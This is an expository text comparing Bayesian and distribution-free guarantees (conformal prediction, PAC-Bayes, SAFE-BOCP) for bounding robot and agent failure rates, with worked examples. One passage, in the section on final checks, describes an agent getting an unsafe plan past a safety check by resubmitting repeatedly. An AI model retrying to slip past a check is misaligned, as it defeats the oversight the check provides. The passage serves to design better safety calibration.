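Bayesian and distribution-free methods can give different answers from the same evidence. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 50 independent runs without a failure, and the engineers want a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. The exact binomial bound is 5.8%. A uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, gives 5.7%. A Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, gives 2.0%.

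All three bounds have the form 1 − 0.05^(1/m), where m is 50 for the exact bound, 51 for the uniform prior and 149 for the Beta(1, 99) prior. The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as one extra clean run, and the Beta(1, 99) prior has the same effect as 99. The 2.0% bound is reasonable only if the engineers have other evidence equivalent to 99 clean runs.

### What is random in each statement

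The exact bound treats the failure rate as fixed and the data as random. If the engineers repeated the whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions, whatever that rate is. The Bayesian bound is conditional on the observed data and treats the rate as uncertain. Given these 50 clean runs, the rate is below 2.0% with probability 95%, provided the prior is right. *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) describes the same difference for prediction intervals. Frequentist coverage averages over both the sample and the new case, while a Bayesian interval's probability is conditional on the observed sample.

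Suppose the true failure rate is 4%. The robot then completes 50 runs without a failure 13% of the time, and the 2.0% bound is too low. With one failure, the same prior gives a bound of 3.1%, which is also too low, and these two cases together make up 40% of all samples. The exact bound is never too low at this failure rate, because it is 5.8% even with no failures.

The Bayesian bound is better if a company builds many robots whose failure rates do follow the Beta(1, 99) distribution. Of the robots that complete 50 clean runs, 95% have a failure rate below the Bayesian bound of 2.0%. Only about one in 7,500 has a rate above the exact bound of 5.8%, so the exact bound is far too cautious in this case.

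The posterior is the same whether the engineers planned 50 runs or stopped when they liked the result, whereas the exact bound requires them to fix the number of runs in advance.

### Certificates and beliefs

An agent that plans several steps ahead needs probabilities that it can update and reuse. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues that conformal sets cannot provide them. A conformal set's guarantee holds under the conditions of its calibration, but the set is not a belief that an agent can use throughout a sequence of decisions.

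Conformal prediction has been compared with a rule studied by the statistician Bruce Hill, which gives equal probability to each gap between the sorted past values and to the ranges below the smallest and above the largest. Suppose a robot's first two prediction errors are 0.700 m and 0.701 m (invented numbers). The rule gives the next error a one-third chance of landing in the 1 mm gap between them. That probability is correct on average over all possible samples, by the same rank argument that underlies conformal prediction, but it is absurd as a belief about this particular gap.

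Datta and colleagues set out five results:

- A conformal interval can change even when the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. In their example, errors have a standard deviation of 1 + x, where x is an input between 0 and 1. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% interval is about ±2.5 if all values of x are equally common and about ±2.1 if low values are more common. At any given x, the outcomes behave the same way in both cases.
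- If an agent uses Hill's rule as its probabilities at every sample size, those probabilities contradict one another. The proof constructs an event that is certain in each of infinitely many cases, which together cover every possibility, yet has an overall probability below 1. A clever opponent could offer the agent a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.
- No ordinary exchangeable probability distribution over an infinite sequence gives Hill's probabilities at every step. "Updating" them is therefore not the same as conditioning on new data in a single model.
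- Conformal rules, once converted into probability distributions, rarely coincide with Bayesian ones. "Rarely" has a topological meaning here and does not refer to how often the two agree in practice.
- Ranks discard information. Unless the ranks happen to contain everything relevant, there is some decision problem in which a rule that uses the full data does better.

The fourth result is weaker than it sounds. Its proof shows that the class of conformal rules is small within the space of all prediction rules, so its overlap with any other class is small too. We can therefore infer little from it about how far conformal predictions are from Bayesian ones.

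None of the five results contradicts the coverage guarantee. Datta and colleagues point out that the inconsistencies arise only when someone converts the sets into probabilities and uses them as beliefs. They also acknowledge that their analysis assumes exchangeable data and shows what can go wrong, but not how often or how badly.

*A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (Caprio, 2025) takes a more favourable view and treats a conformal procedure as describing a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, if four of 99 calibration errors exceed 1 m, the probability that the next error exceeds 1 m lies between 0 and 5%. An agent can use such ranges to compare actions by their worst expected loss. Caprio also proves that, under regularity conditions, conformal regions built from a Bayesian model converge to that model's own regions as the amount of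 data grows.

### If the agent needs only a final check

Datta and colleagues recommend using a probability model for planning and updating, with conformal calibration as a last check on the result. If the check only allows or blocks a plan, and no later step treats its threshold as a probability, the contradictions between beliefs do not arise. The check still depends on the mix of inputs, so a threshold calibrated mostly on easy tasks can be too lenient for hard ones.

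An agent can also get an unsafe plan past a final check by retrying. Suppose the check lets through 5% of unsafe plans, and every plan the agent can produce for some task is unsafe. If it submits 20 plans and their results are independent, at least one passes with probability 64%. Engineers should therefore calibrate on complete runs that include the retries, so that each data point records whether the plan finally carried out was safe.

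### A Bayesian calculation that gives conformal answers

Conformal risk control also has a Bayesian derivation. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, start by writing the average loss as the area under its quantile curve, which lists the possible losses from smallest to largest. The n calibration losses are points on this curve, but their horizontal positions are unknown. If the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the n + 1 gaps between positions, including the gaps at both ends, follow a Dirichlet distribution in which every way of dividing the total probability is equally likely.

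To be safe, the method gives each gap the loss at its upper end, and the last gap the maximum loss B. The expected loss is then at most

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where ℓ₍₁₎ to ℓ₍ₙ₎ are the sorted losses and U₁ to Uₙ₊₁ are the gaps. The mean of L⁺ is (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B)/(n + 1), which is exactly the quantity that conformal risk control keeps at or below α.

For the robot's 50 clean runs, only the last gap contributes to L⁺. The mean of L⁺ is 1/51, or 2.0%, and its 95th percentile is 5.8%, the same as the exact binomial bound. Conformal risk control uses the mean, but engineers who want high confidence need the percentile.

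Snell and Griffiths tested a rule that requires L⁺ to be at most α with probability 95%. In 10,000 simulated trials with ten calibration cases each and α = 0.4, conformal risk control chose a setting with a true risk above α in 20.92% of trials. Their rule chose such a setting in 0.11% of trials, so it was much more cautious than the 5% limit required. Its average risk was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for conformal risk control.

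The cost was lower with more data. In a test on labelling the objects in photographs, with 1,000 calibration images, the loss was the share of objects missed:

| Method | Trials above the target risk | Average labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths's rule | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| An earlier high-confidence method using Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0% | 3.57 |

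Conformal risk control did not fail in these tests, because it limits only the average risk over trials. The table shows that high confidence can have very little added downside.

Snell and Griffiths state that their bound holds for any prior consistent with the data, but their calculation keeps the Dirichlet distribution for the gaps even after the losses are known, and not every prior justifies that. Someone who was almost certain beforehand that the robot fails half the time would reject that step and would not conclude from 50 runs without a failure that the failure rate is below 5.8%. The method also assumes independent data from unchanged conditions, so it does not cover an agent that changes its own data.

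### Bayesian scores with conformal calibration

A Bayesian model can also supply the nonconformity score. Its posterior predictive distribution gives a probability density for each possible outcome, averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible. The full conformal version that Deliu and Liseo describe adds a candidate outcome to the data, refits the model and computes the density at every data point. It keeps the candidate unless the candidate's density is among the lowest.

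Coverage is at least 1 − α for exchangeable data, even if the model and the prior are both wrong. The sets are smaller with a good prior and larger than necessary with a bad one. Deliu and Liseo report Peter Hoff's result that, for broad classes of distributions, a version of this score gives the smallest expected set size, averaged over the prior, among methods with at least the same coverage.

That version leaves out each data point when scoring it, so with 99 past cases and 200 candidate outcomes, it would need 200 × 100 = 20,000 model fits. Reweighting one set of posterior samples avoids the refitting. In the simplest case, each sampled parameter value gets a weight proportional to the candidate's probability under that value. Split conformal prediction takes even less computation, but it leaves less data for fitting the model.

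The same idea could work for a guardrail, although this is an inference and not a proposal in the paper. Engineers could use the posterior probability of harm only to rank proposed runs from safest to most dangerous, and set the cutoff with conformal risk control. If every posterior probability were ten times too low, the ranking would not change, so the guardrail would accept the same runs. The limit would still hold only on average and only for exchangeable runs, whereas the uncalibrated posterior is an estimate, even if inaccurate, of the risk of the specific run.

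### Bounds that survive a wrong prior

PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior in a different way. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies before seeing the data, and another, P, afterwards. P does not have to be the Bayesian posterior. For costs between 0 and 1 and N independent training environments, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true cost ≤ training cost + √((D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

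D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far P has moved from the prior. Both costs are averages over policies drawn from P. A poor prior makes D large and the bound loose, but the bound stays valid. It also holds for every P at once, so the engineers can search for the best policy on the same data without invalidating the bound.

This freedom makes the bound looser. For a single policy with 50 clean runs and δ = 0.05, a tighter form of the inequality gives an upper bound of 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the exact bound. If the engineers pick one of 50 policies after seeing the data, with a uniform prior, D is ln 50 and the bound is 17.4%, while dividing δ by 50 and using the exact bound gives 12.9%. PAC-Bayes is more useful when there are too many policies to count, as with the weights of a neural network.

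Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the method to robots. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid randomly placed cylinders using a depth sensor. The engineers' prior was uniform over 50 steering policies, and δ was 0.01:

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
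| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

For a continuous family of policies with ten parameters, the bound from 100 environments was 22.4%, while the true rate was about 7.5%. A neural network trained to grasp 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new objects.

The researchers also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is encouraging, but two failures in 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. The theorem also does not cover differences between the simulator and reality.

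A further version of the bound still holds when the environment changes, provided the engineers know a limit on the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. With a limit of 0.082, which covered a shift towards larger obstacles, 5,000 training environments gave a bound of 19.7% on the collision rate, and the true rate after the shift was 8.2%. As with other robust bounds, the limit on the shift has to come from outside the data.

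The guarantee applies to average performance over policies drawn at random from P, so an individual policy can be much worse. If P gives 10% probability to a policy that always crashes and 90% to one that never does, the average crash rate is 10%. Engineers who draw one policy and install it permanently have a 10% chance of installing the one that always crashes.

### Safe tuning without a known norm limit

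SafeOpt, the Bayesian method for tuning a robot without unsafe tests, depends on a limit that engineers usually cannot determine. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* replaces this limit with feedback from the tests. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, uses the same kind of lower bound on the clearance as SafeOpt, but adjusts the multiple of the standard deviation after every test, much as adaptive conformal inference adjusts its error level. The multiple rises after an unsafe test and falls after a safe one. If it becomes infinite, the method tests only settings already known to be safe.

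Suppose the engineers plan 50 tests and allow 10% of them to be unsafe. With the step size from the paper's simulations and a starting multiple of zero, an unsafe first test restricts the next seven tests to settings known to be safe. At most five of the 50 tests can be unsafe, whatever the true relation between setting and clearance.

The theorem is stated for every positive violation rate, but its proof works only if the budget is large enough. With the same step size and starting point, the budget must be at least 1.5 violations, which requires at least 150 tests at α = 0.01. With a budget below one violation, the guarantee could fail at the first test outside the known safe settings.

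The simulations compared the two methods over 20 tests with α = 0.1. With the right kernel and norm limit, SafeOpt ran no unsafe tests and reached about 83% of the best possible performance, while SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5%. With the wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP kept its violation rate below 10% and reached about 87.5%. SafeOpt performed better, but only by exceeding the 10% violation limit.

If clearance measurements are noisy, SAFE-BOCP also counts narrow passes as unsafe. With 25 tests, δ = 0.1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the extra margin is 0.13 m. The engineers must then assume a limit on how often large noise occurs, but they still don't have to assume anything about the clearance function.

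SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, no test is unsafe. This is stronger than SAFE-BOCP's guarantee if SafeOpt's assumptions hold. SAFE-BOCP suits tests where a violation only spoils a measurement or triggers an emergency stop. It would be a poor choice where a violation could cause a fall, such as near a stairwell.

### Choosing between them for an agent

Dependence between runs affects both kinds of guarantee. If the robot's 50 clean runs took place in five buildings, and runs in the same building always succeed or fail together, the exact bound rises to 45%. A Bayesian model can represent any degree of dependence between independence and this extreme, but 50 clean runs cannot distinguish a low failure rate from strong clustering, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. A model helps more when it correctly describes how the agent's actions affect later data. For example,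 the dependent-data harm bound allows such feedback if the true theory is among those considered.

A Bayesian model can also make predictions for conditions in which the robot has never been tested. If every test took place in bright light, reweighting cannot produce a finite disc for darkness. A Bayesian model that relates light to prediction error can, but the data cannot be used to check whether that relation holds in the dark.

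For rare harm, Bayesian and distribution-free guarantees differ mostly in where their evidence comes from. An exact 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the harm rate requires 29,956 runs without harm. A Bayesian can reach the same bound after 50 such runs with a Beta(1, 29,906) prior, but the prior supplies 99.8% of the evidence. Such a prior may be justified if it summarises tests of the brakes and sensors or well-established physics. If it only expresses confidence in the design, the 50 runs will do little to correct it.

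Only the Bayesian approach is meant to give a probability of harm for one particular action. If a photograph shows that the straps on a stack of crates are loose, the posterior probability of harm rises for that stack. Distribution-free methods can use the photograph in their score, but their guarantee still holds on average over many encounters, not for that stack.

Distribution-free methods usually need less computation than Bayesian ones. Split conformal prediction sorts a list of scores, while an exact posterior over realistic theories is infeasible to compute. PAC-Bayes can also be computationally demanding. In the ten-parameter obstacle test, evaluating the chosen distribution took 30,000 sampled policies in each of 100 environments. At about 0.01 seconds per run, those three million simulated runs take more than eight hours on a single processor. An approximate posterior is safest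 when used as the score in a conformal procedure, because its errors then make the prediction sets larger but do not reduce the guaranteed coverage.
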